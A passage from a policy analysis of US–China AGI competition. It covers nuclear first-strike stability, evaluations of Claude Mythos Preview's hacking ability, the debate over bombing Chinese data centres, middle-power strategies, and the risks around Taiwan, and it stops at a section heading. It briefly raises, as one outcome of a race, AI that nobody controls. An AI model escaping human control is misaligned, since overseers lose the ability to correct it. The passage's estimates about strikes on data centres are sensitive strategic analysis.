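Even if no country could carry out a disarming strike, a government might believe that its rival could. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. The attack inequality likewise uses the government's own estimate of its rival's chance of gaining a decisive advantage.

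Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a leader expects to lose 100 if the rival strikes first, 95 if the leader strikes first, and nothing if neither strikes. The two losses are close because most weapons on both sides would survive. Striking first makes sense only if the leader is more than 95% sure that the rival is about to attack. If the leader then comes to believe that AI lets whoever strikes first destroy much of the other's arsenal, and so would lose only 50 by striking first, being more than 50% sure is enough. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives each side another reason to expect an attack.

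Frightened governments may also put themselves at greater risk from their own weapons. They might build more warheads, hide bombs abroad or give junior officers more freedom to launch. Each step would raise the risk of an accident or an unauthorised attack.

Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI can do, at least while its rival feels insecure. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because AI companies attract investors by overselling AGI, and their claims get much more attention than the US government's.

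### The Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, is modeled on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Once both superpowers had forces that could ride out an attack, neither had to launch at the first warning or had much to gain from striking first.

Applied to AI, the strategy has two main parts. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that rivals would gain less by attacking American projects. It would also prepare to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons quickly as they appeared. This would make it safer for the United States to be behind for a while, so it would have less reason to attack a rival that was ahead.

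*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique on a blog, lists the measures in more detail. Companies would harden and disperse their data centres, duplicate essential equipment and protect key staff. A new Strategic AI Response Agency would speed up work on countermeasures, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for threatening military uses of AI abroad.

Unlike MAIM, this plan does not require a government to know when its rival is about to reach superintelligence. It is also less provocative, because nobody can attack another country with a spare data centre. According to the critique, the plan is contradictory because Frelinger and Mueller doubt that spies could see AGI coming but expect the intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of it. This objection is weaker than it looks because the two tasks differ. A new missile defence, for example, needs factories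 and tests, which leave more traces than an improvement in a company's software.

Cost is a more serious objection, although the strategy's supporters call it relatively cheap. In his earlier chapter, Mueller himself warned that a country pays for most defences up front, that they can slow research, and that protecting most of an industry achieves little if an attacker can target the rest. Private companies also own most American AI, and they may refuse to pay for protection against a war they don't expect.

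One country is also unlikely to achieve stability this way on its own. Protecting American data centres would not make China's missiles any safer, and according to the critique, Beijing might see the work as preparation for a bid for dominance. China's forces would also have to be able to survive an attack for neither side to gain by striking first. The United States would then have to accept Chinese submarines and launchers that were harder to find, which no American government is likely to welcome.

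### Would a first mover's lead last?

Rideout makes most sense if the first country to reach AGI would not gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. According to the *Analytical Evaluation Report*, Frelinger and Mueller do not rule out such an advantage, but they think relying on it would be reckless. A sprint to AGI succeeds only if the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, no rival attacks in the meantime, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If these five conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of being met, all five would be met only about a third of the time.

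There are good reasons to doubt that reaching AGI first would do much to decide the competition. Stokes's report for CNAS points out that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and power by finding valuable tasks that it does more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this could sometimes be unworkable. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the competition to a marathon in which success depends on how widely a country uses AI.

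Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that AI will cause accidents, and that a country that handles them better could overtake one that started earlier. Suppose the leader gains 10 a year from AI but loses 4 to accidents and disruption. A follower starts two years later, also gains 10 a year, and loses only 1. The leader nets 6 a year and the follower 9, so the follower catches up six years after the leader began.

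These arguments work better for economic power than for military power. Even if a lead lasted only six years, its holder could use it to disarm every other country in the second year, so Rideout depends on Fearon being right that arsenals would survive. The anonymous critique makes a similar point about AI that improves itself, which could leave a country that was riding out the transition further behind every month.

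Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Perry World House volume, expected in 2025 that leads would be short and that nobody would be sure how large they were. They thought this uncertainty would discourage the leader from doing anything drastic. They also assumed that breakthroughs would be fairly public, because private companies would make them. Private companies did make the breakthroughs in 2026, but they kept some of the most important ones to themselves.

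### What a lead gave in hacking

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented example. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* estimates that the model was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The estimate is based on about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the same trend, so Anthropic led its nearest competitor by only months.

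It is less clear how much better the model was at finding new flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 baseline in May, but Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's programme for these organisations offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

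Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, where an attacker has to complete a long series of steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on such tasks. The model completed one simulation in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

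These results are a reason to check the connections around a nuclear command network, such as suppliers' computers and maintenance equipment. Stuxnet damaged machinery inside a closely guarded Iranian plant long before hackers had AI to help them. But the results are not evidence that AI can break into the command network itself, because it should be among the best-defended systems a country has.

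### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws have always existed in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

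Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. The US government has also been somewhat unclear about the danger. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies said jointly the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, takes the companies' announcement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography is imminent.

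For a time, two American companies and their government knew of flaws in widely used cryptography that other governments may not have known about. This is closer to the secret advantage Aschenbrenner predicted than anything Mythos Preview did. But two laboratories found such weaknesses independently within months, so a third could do the same, and a replacement for the vulnerable cryptography already exists.

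There is no public evidence that the flaws affect any country's nuclear forces. Breaking a code might let an attacker read messages, and perhaps forge them or learn where mobile launchers are going. It would not destroy a missile or help against the single-use printed codes that Fearon recommends.

A Chinese official reading the announcement cannot tell which algorithms are weak, or whether American intelligence agencies have used the flaws to read Chinese military messages. The safe response is to assume they have and replace the codes, which is much cheaper than building new submarines. But until the codes are replaced, Chinese leaders may trust their command network a little less than they did in November.

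## US exercises and the debate over striking Chinese data centres

Nobody can know in advance what American leaders would believe about a Chinese AGI project or do about it. Some evidence comes from exercises in which officials and experts play the president's advisers, and from a debate that began in September 2026 over whether the United States should plan to bomb Chinese data centres.

### The Day After AGI exercises

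RAND's Day After AGI exercises simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet members and other senior officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, staff present options, and the participants recommend a response. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that it has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises.

RAND's AGI exercises use a method called "The Day After", which RAND developed to study nuclear proliferation and later applied to attacks on information systems. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six sessions about a war between Iran and the United States around the year 2000. That war came a quarter of a century later than in the scenario, but the sessions were meant to help officials think through a new kind of problem, not to forecast one. Girven, who works on the AGI exercises at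 RAND, likewise says their goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

The exercise most relevant to a race is Two Moonshots. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, summarise six runs of it. Each had two turns:

1. American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months.
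2. A leading American AI company asks for direct government support, because its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims is AGI.

The Chinese budget looks less startling than it did in 2025 because four American companies now plan to spend more than three times as much in a year. It would still be an enormous increase for China.

RAND's exercises are small. Ten runs of an exercise about an AI-designed virus involved 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts, or about 12 per run (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*). If the groups in Two Moonshots were of similar size, about 70 people took part.

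The participants first had to decide whether to believe the technical claims, both China's 12-month schedule and the American company's announcement. They often recommended investing more and relaxing energy regulations, and they discussed giving AI companies access to classified data. Some of these measures, such as those meant to add power stations, would come too late to help much if China really were 12 months from AGI.

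The participants disagreed more about strategy. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American work, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

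This is roughly what the models of preventive attack predict. The exercises also point to another danger, because the procedures that officials would bypass might otherwise catch a mistake about how close China is. But "aggressive" need not mean violent. The summary by Predd and colleagues mentions measures that could make a crisis with China less stable, but it mentions no recommendation to attack.

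### What the exercises can and cannot show

Two Moonshots is good evidence about what American officials would want to know. If six groups all struggle to judge whether a claim of AGI is true, a real Principals Committee probably would too. Participants in another exercise, about a robot insurgency, concluded that most of the useful work must happen before a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists their priorities as rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan.

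The exercises are much weaker evidence about what a president would decide. Suppose all six groups had rejected a military strike. This would not rule out a strike, because if 39% of future cabinets would choose one, there would still be a 5% chance that six cabinets picked at random would all refuse (0.61^6). The groups were also not a random sample, since the participants had agreed to spend a day on AGI, which suggests that they took it more seriously than most officials do.

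Expecting a first-mover advantage may lead people to want an aggressive response, but people who already favour a hard line on China may also be more inclined to believe that losing the race would be a disaster. RAND could test the link by giving similar groups different intelligence about how long a lead would last and seeing whether their recommendations changed.

In Two Moonshots, China also featured only in a report that it had started a programme. There was no Chinese team to respond to the Americans' moves, and nobody would be harmed if the Americans made a misjudgement.

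### What the CNAS report recommends

Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, published *Superpowers and AGI* for CNAS on 27 August 2026. The report takes it as given that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks what the United States and China would then do. It divides the competition into four phases:

1. Both states are pursuing AGI.
2. One state is on the cusp of it.
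3. One state has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

CNAS notes that these phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. This would make intervention hard to plan, because the case for it is strongest in the second phase, which a government might recognise only after it had ended.

Stokes considers diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks and military force as ways to keep China from getting AGI first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the report as saying that the state that is behind could sabotage the leader's systems by hacking them or infiltrating its sites, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The report also says that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". The bombing could come before China had AGI, or afterwards against the data centres running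 it. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, the report calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

One of the report's nine headline recommendations is to run a scenario that would show when and how American leaders could intervene to stop China from building AGI. Others are to set up diplomatic channels with China and to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. None of the nine is to bomb any target. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes went a little further and said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

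Many news outlets dropped these distinctions. In its German-language headline, WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) described a proposal that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres, and called it insane. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, also treated the strikes as a recommendation. Wilkins's headline, that it was time to "consider" strikes, was more accurate. 何 separated the report's recommendations from Stokes's remarks at the event.

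Still, the critics had some grounds to object. Participants in the recommended exercise are asked when and how to intervene, but not whether to, so they are likely to produce a plan for intervening. The exercise would be more useful, and would probably alarm Beijing less, if it included a well-informed Chinese team and allowed the Americans to do nothing.

### Reactions in the United States and China

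William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned that any strike on Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear-armed countries. He said it would be extremely reckless to attack them over how China might or might not use them. This is the usual objection to preventive attack, and it is stronger for data centres than for most targets because they have so many ordinary uses.

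The most detailed Chinese reply came from Hu Xijin (胡锡进), the former editor-in-chief of the party newspaper Global Times. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, 胡 (2026) wrote that China should treat a US strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American bases and American-owned data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and then targets in the United States with conventionally armed intercontinental missiles. Hu also wants China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, up from about 620 in January. His stated aim is to make people like Stokes afraid even to think of bombing China.

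Hu intends this as deterrence by punishment, but carrying out the punishment this way would be very dangerous. As Delaney pointed out in discussing MAIM, the United States seems unable to tell whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile is nuclear. American leaders would have perhaps half an hour to decide whether to believe that Hu's missiles carried ordinary explosives.

Hu holds no office, and he acknowledged that officials in neither country discuss such showdowns in public. Other Chinese commentary was angry but less specific. 观察者网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) called the idea reckless, but added that a think tank's report is not a US government decision. 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), from a Shanghai broadcaster, attributed the talk of attack to American anxiety.

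No Chinese counterpart to the Day After AGI exercises appears to be public. Hu's article supports this, since it calls on Chinese think tanks to answer CNAS with their own proposals. China's armed forces could run such an exercise in private. *PLA Daily Translation* is an English version of an article on AGI and warfare from the Chinese military's newspaper. Its two authors work at China's National Defense University, and one of them, Hu Xiaofeng, designed the military's first large computer wargaming system. The article is a sign that senior military thinkers take AGI seriously, but it is not a plan for stopping an American project.

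By contrast, a commentary from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the United States and China should discuss AI safety because some of the worst risks cross borders, though it accepts that no major power wants to fall behind in AI. China's public writing includes both threats of retaliation and offers to talk, but none of it shows what Chinese leaders would do if they thought the United States was about to reach AGI.

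### How many data centres would an attacker have to hit?

China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024, in every region of the country, according to Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025). Some of these may never have opened, and many are small. Even Huawei's site at Horinger, one of the biggest, has only about 4% of China's compute. An attacker would have to destroy a dozen sites of that size to halve China's compute, and China probably doesn't have that many, so the real number of targets would be higher.

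Some of the chips would also be hard to find. Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's compute, and their owners have good reason to hide them. Chinese companies rent other chips in Malaysia and elsewhere, where the United States could cut off access without a military strike.

An attacker might not need to destroy half of the total. If China were training its best model at a single site, hitting that site could interrupt the training. Commercial satellite images are good enough to show which of Horinger's buildings are running, but not what the chips are computing. The United States would need a spy or a hacker to find that out, and someone with that much access might be able to corrupt the training run without a military strike.

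A strike would also do less good once training was finished, when copies of the model could be anywhere.

### Hardening and rebuilding

A large data centre would be difficult to protect from missiles because its cooling equipment has to release heat outdoors and it needs a great deal of electricity from outside. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that a single training run will soon need as much as a gigawatt, enough for a city. An attacker could therefore hit substations or cooling towers instead of the main building. That would stop the computers, but most of the chips would survive, and the owner could use them again after repairing the site or moving them elsewhere.

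How long repairs would take depends on spare parts. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) lists transformers, copper cabling and fibre optics among the materials essential to American data centres. China makes much of this equipment itself, so it could probably repair its sites faster than the United States could. Chinese projects can also go from planning to operation in months, while American ones take years, according to *America’s AI doomers are doing Beijing’s work*, a Washington Examiner opinion article hostile to critics of data centres.

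Chips would be the harder part to replace. Huawei is expected to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. At that rate, replacing the chips at Horinger would take about five weeks. If an attack destroyed half of China's compute, Huawei would need more than a year to replace it, even if its factories and memory supply were untouched.

In peacetime, the United States could replace chips much faster than China could. Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's, and two and a half weeks of that output would refill even Colossus 2. But Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, and a war with China could well cut the supply. If the two countries began bombing each other's data centres, the United States would have far more compute to lose and might be unable to replace any of it.

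American agencies increasingly rely on that compute too. According to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), the government is rapidly building AI into defence and critical infrastructure, so interruptions at data centres could endanger vital national functions. In October 2025, a software fault at an Amazon data centre in northern Virginia disrupted banks and government offices and caused more than 6.5 million website outages, by the Foreign Policy Research Institute's count.

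### Data centres in the 2026 Iran war

Both sides attacked data centres in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. In March, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, according to Georgia Tech. Iranian state media also claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April.

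The Washington Times (2026) reports that the American and Israeli side hit a data centre that processed banking transactions, which sources described as the main way of paying Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The strike seems to have had a financial aim. The Guards reportedly threatened to hit the Stargate AI data centre in the Emirates if the United States bombed Iran's electricity grid.

These attacks make it harder to argue that data centres are off limits in war. They are poor evidence that bombing could stop an AGI project, because the known targets handled banking and ordinary cloud services, and no report links them to a delay in developing a frontier model. Like most past attacks on nuclear facilities, they also took place in a war already under way. An American strike on China in peacetime would be a much bigger step.

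Iran damaged American companies' property without reaching American territory. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that where to build frontier AI data centres is now a strategic decision as well as a commercial one. Hu's threat against American-owned data centres in the Asia-Pacific fits this argument, because China could hit them more easily than sites in Tennessee, and perhaps with a smaller risk of nuclear retaliation.

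### Would a strike be worth the risk?

The attack inequality gives a rough idea of how safe a strike would have to be. Horinger and the two other sites thought to match it hold about an eighth of China's compute. Suppose that China had a 60% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, that destroying all three sites would cut that chance by an eighth, and that American leaders considered Chinese domination as bad as nuclear war. The strike would then be worth it only if its chance of causing nuclear war were below about 7.5% (0.125 × 0.6). If the three sites housed the whole project and China could not move it, the strike might remove half the danger, and leaders might accept a risk of up to 30%.

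It would be hard to keep the risk low because Horinger is in Inner Mongolia, where China has also built one of its new fields of nuclear missile silos. Chinese officers watching bombers or missiles head for the region could not be sure the target was a data centre. They might think the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear weapons, and they would have very little time to find out.

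## What countries behind the two leaders can do

Only the United States and China have a serious chance of building superintelligence first, but a war between them, or a lasting victory for either, would affect every other country. Those countries can try to secure a share of the leaders' AI or try to restrain the leaders. So far, nearly all have sought a share.

*The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) describes three ways for "middle powers" such as France, India and Britain to get frontier AI. They can ally closely with one leader (which the paper calls bandwagoning), bargain with both, or build it at home. These countries have capable governments and large economies but too little money, energy and compute to reach the frontier alone. They cannot stockpile AI as they might stockpile fuel, because every request to a frontier model runs on computers that the provider, or the provider's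 government, can switch off.

### Allying with a leader

An ally can offer a leader something useful, such as energy, money or diplomatic support, in return for chips and models. Britain has tied itself to the American AI industry in this way. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tests the leading American models, and that a technology agreement with Washington involves £31 billion of investment in British AI infrastructure. But in December 2025 the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain over a dispute about food safety standards.

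In June 2026 the US government showed Europe how quickly access can end when it blocked Anthropic's newest models over safety, within days of their release. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reports that Europeans called it a "wake-up call". Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) describes how some early testers, including the American company Cisco, kept a preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access. After two weeks the US government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American companies, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that the EU waited three months for that model.

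The order applied to American customers too, so it doesn't look like an attempt to coerce Europe. It should still worry allies, because it means they can lose access without having done anything to offend the United States. By July, Washington was deciding which NATO members could use the models best at hacking. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, found allies arguing about this in the corridors rather than in the meetings.

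The Gulf states have bargained from a better position because they can offer cheap energy and a lot of capital. The United Arab Emirates was the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats this as aligning with the United States from a position of strength. Negele and colleagues describe a deal under which the Emirates could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, but must invest in American data centres on a similar scale and adopt American security standards.

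Hosting data centres gives a country limited control. The Emirates could cut the power to an American data centre or seize it, but the models would soon be out of date and the United States could refuse to replace the chips. The Gulf's share of the world's computing capacity will also stay small. Europe 2031 lists plans for 5 gigawatts in the Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, together about 2% of the world capacity it projects for 2031. The sites are within range of Iranian drones, which hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026.

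AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) is much gloomier about alliances. It assumes that no international agreement stops the race and that AI takes over AI research, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. The race then ends with one superpower dominant, with an attack by the superpower that is losing, or with AI that nobody controls. In this model, allying with a superpower is a "Vassal's Wager" that succeeds only if the patron wins, avoids a major war, keeps control of its AI, and then respects the ally's independence when nothing compels it to. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of winning were 70% and the chance of meeting each of the other three conditions were 80%, the wager would succeed about 36% of the time.

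A war or an uncontrolled AI would harm neutral countries as well as allies, so neither is much of a reason to avoid an alliance. The better objection is that an ally may give up its bargaining power early in return for promises it can't enforce later.

### Bargaining with both

A country that hedges makes the two leaders compete for its business. Malaysia has courted data-centre investment from both. Japan hedges less. According to Chatham House, it relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies for computing while funding its own Japanese-language models. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, make hedging easier because nobody can withdraw a copy once it has been downloaded, though that copy will gradually fall behind newer models.

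Hedging between the two leaders works only while they tolerate it. The American rules of November 2026 already restrict Malaysia's chip purchases and its data centres' business with Chinese companies. If the leaders divide the world into blocs, both may distrust a country that has stayed on good terms with each, and withhold their best systems from it.

A country outside both blocs could be useful to both. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) compares South Korea, Singapore and India, and argues that such "swing states" can mediate between great powers that can't verify each other's AI capabilities or promises. For example, they might certify what a system can do. This role is plausible, but it depends on the leaders wanting to reassure each other.

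### Building models at home

France has backed the AI developer Mistral, and Canada has backed Cohere, partly to have a fallback if foreign companies cut off access to their models. A domestic model could keep a hospital running even if it isn't the best in the world, but it would help less against a foreign army or hackers with better models.

Negele and colleagues concluded that Europe isn't ready for AGI, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. In 2025 Europe's best models were 6 to 12 months behind American and Chinese ones, and it had about 5% of the world's AI compute. Its start-ups got around 6% of the investment in AI start-ups in the first half of 2024. Industrial electricity in Europe cost 158% more than in the United States in 2023, and approval for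 a new data centre took about four years.

European governments may also be slow to notice what is happening. The EU's AI Office started with €46 million, less than half of what Britain gave its institute, and it has no mandate to work on defence. Germany had no equivalent institute.

The study's research ended in November 2025, so some of its numbers are out of date. But Negele and colleagues correctly warned that Europe should not count on keeping its access to the best models, about six months before Washington's block. They pointed out that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted chips for 18 EU members, including NATO allies.

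The obvious remedy is to pool money. The usual model is Airbus, which several European countries created to compete with American aircraft makers. The EU planned up to five "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and by November 2026 the plan had grown to seven for about €30 billion. Seven gigafactories of the minimum size would have about 700,000 chips in total. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, although the European chips should be better than H100s.

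Revenue is an even bigger problem, because frontier developers need it to pay for the next model. Mistral earned $30 million in 2024, while OpenAI was earning at a rate of $10 billion a year by June 2025. Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that an underfunded attempt to compete could leave a country in an unprofitable second tier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* says it is unclear whether AI sovereignty is "more than a pipe dream" for middle powers, particularly if AI begins to improve itself.

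Leicht and Ball (2026) propose in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies. This is more realistic, but it makes access to foreign models even more important. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that these countries promise to buy from one another's AI companies, which would give those companies steady revenue. Negele and colleagues want the EU to commission a major report, ideally delivered within six months. That seems modest given the urgency they describe, and by their own account, a year after its last such report, the EU had fully carried out only 43 of the 383 recommendations.

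### Withholding machines and chips

A few countries without nuclear weapons control something both leaders need. The Netherlands has the strongest position, because only ASML makes EUV machines. Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to build rival machines and failed. The laser system alone has 457,329 parts. Chipmakers also need ASML to service their existing machines, so the Dutch government still has leverage after a sale.

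The Dutch have used this power at Washington's urging, and it slowed China's chip industry. Using it against the United States would be much harder. ASML's machines need a light source made by its American division, Cymer, so Washington could retaliate by blocking the supply. Europe also depends on the United States for defence, energy and cloud computing. Negele and colleagues describe the result as a kind of mutual deterrence. Japan and South Korea are in a similar position, because they supply chipmaking machinery and memory but rely on American troops for their defence.

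An essay from Forethought, a research group, argues that allies should be prepared to use this leverage anyway. They would keep supplying the United States with chips as long as it shared its best AI, and threaten to supply China instead if it refused. The essay acknowledges that this is far outside what governments would now consider. The threat is barely credible coming from Taiwan, which would have to supply the world's best chips to the country that threatens to invade it.

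Forethought also suggests giving allies "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. This resembles MAIM, except that the United States would have to consent. It might agree while it still badly needed foreign chips, but it would have little reason to once it had superintelligence. AI Scenarios predicts that the superpowers will build their own complete supply chains within "a handful of years". That may be too fast for EUV machines, but it suggests that the allies' leverage will not last.

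### Pressing for limits together

The EU has had some success getting AI companies to accept rules. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others have signed its code of practice, which commits them to assess systemic risks and improve their cybersecurity. They signed partly because the EU has about 440 million consumers and 17% of the world's GDP, and because maintaining a separate European version of a model is expensive.

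However, a rule about what companies may sell in Europe only weakly restrains a race, because the most dangerous systems may be ones that a company or government keeps for itself. A larger group of countries could add export bans and sanctions, but the leaders could offer individual members good terms to leave. Even the EU struggles to act together in foreign policy, where a single member can delay the others, as Hungary did when it vetoed €18 billion in aid for Ukraine.

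### What nuclear weapons add

Russia, France and Britain could threaten to use nuclear weapons against a country that was about to build superintelligence, while Japan and Germany could not. But the threat would be very hard to believe. A nuclear strike on a nuclear-armed leader would make nuclear war almost certain, so *r* in the attack inequality would be close to 1. Since *s* and *q* can't be more than 1, the strike could make sense only if the attacker considered being dominated worse than being destroyed. AI Scenarios adds that any nuclear red line would be hazy and "terminal", so the threatening state couldn't increase the pressure step by step.

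Nuclear weapons are much more useful for limiting what the winner can demand, because confrontations between nuclear-armed states depend on what Winter-Levy called the "balance of nerves" on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Even if Russia fell ten years behind in AI, its nuclear weapons could still make invading it unacceptably dangerous. Germany and Japan rely on an American promise to retaliate on their behalf, and that promise protects them least when the threat comes from the United States. Denmark, another American ally without nuclear weapons, has already faced American pressure over Greenland.

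A nuclear arsenal can also make sabotage safer for the country that attempts it. In 2026 Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, bombed American-owned data centres, but they were outside the United States and the war had already begun. Russia could hack an American AI project or damage its power supply with less risk to its own survival than Iran would face, because its nuclear weapons give it less reason to fear invasion in return. It would still risk escalation, and the sabotage would probably only delay the project.

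The smaller arsenals may be the first to lose their deterrent value. Britain and France each sometimes have only one missile submarine at sea, so an attacker that learned to track submarines would have far fewer to find than against the United States or Russia. Britain also draws its missiles from a stock that the United States maintains, which makes a British nuclear threat against an American AI project especially implausible. Rendall and colleagues warn that weaker nuclear states that are losing ground might automate their decisions to launch, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. That might preserve the threat of retaliation, but it would make an accidental war more likely.

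Nuclear weapons give Russia, France and Britain protection that Japan and Germany lack, but very little influence over whether anyone builds superintelligence. The Netherlands probably has more influence over that than any of them.

### How Taiwan could turn the contest into a war

China claimed Taiwan long before AI mattered, but AI gives it another motive to move against Taiwan. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* names the Taiwan Strait as a possible flash point in the AI contest. If China's leaders thought the United States was about to pull decisively ahead, they could try to stop the flow of chips from Taiwan, which would be less dangerous than bombing data centres in America. They might not have to attack the chip factories, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and a blockade could shut them down.

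American export controls may have made it more tempting for China to cut off the supply of Taiwanese AI chips. The fewer of these chips China can buy, the less it loses if nobody can buy them. China would gain little by capturing the factories, though, because they need constant service and parts from ASML and American companies, and the defenders might disable them first.

The United States might fight to keep its supply, which would turn an attempt to hold back American AI into a war between nuclear-armed states. A war could also start without any plan to affect the race, because a quarrel over the island would be more dangerous if both governments believed their future in AI depended on it.

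The table shows what each country would lose if the factories were destroyed at the end of 2026. It assumes that the world then has 60 million H100-equivalents and that the United States has 72% of them.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute it would keep | About 43 million H100-equivalents | About 2.9 million |
| New AI chips it would lose | Nearly all its best ones | Smuggled, licensed and rented American chips |
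| Production it would still have | TSMC's American plants, still a small part of the total | Huawei's chips from SMIC, about 880,000 H100-equivalents a year |
| Damage to the wider economy | Severe | Probably worse, since China is more exposed to chip shortages |

China would therefore slow the growth of the American lead, but it wouldn't take the lead for years. Even if Huawei doubled its output every year and the United States got no new chips, China would not overtake the United States until 2031. Huawei would struggle to grow that quickly, because a war would make foreign memory even harder to get.

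It is hard to predict when an attack would be most tempting. As TSMC moves more production to the United States, destroying its Taiwanese plants would do less harm to American AI, so China might feel it had to act soon. But the United States might also become less willing to defend Taiwan, which would give China a reason to wait.

China's willingness to cut off Taiwan depends largely on how many more chips its leaders think superintelligence will need. If they believe it will take several more years of chip production, cutting off Taiwan could seem worth terrible economic damage. But if they believe American data centres already have enough chips, a war over Taiwan would not stop the project they fear, and might persuade the United States to finish it faster.

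## Proposals for a verified halt or slowdown

An agreement between the United States and China to stop or slow AI development would remove much of the reason to race, sabotage or attack. Models of the race suggest that each country might hold back if it were reasonably confident that the other was doing the same, and effective inspections could provide that confidence.

Some proposals would halt the development of more capable general AI, perhaps for decades. Others would only "pace" it by limiting how quickly AI can be used to build better AI. A halt would be easier to verify in one important way, because training a new model leaves more evidence than using an existing one for research.

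### MIRI's draft agreement

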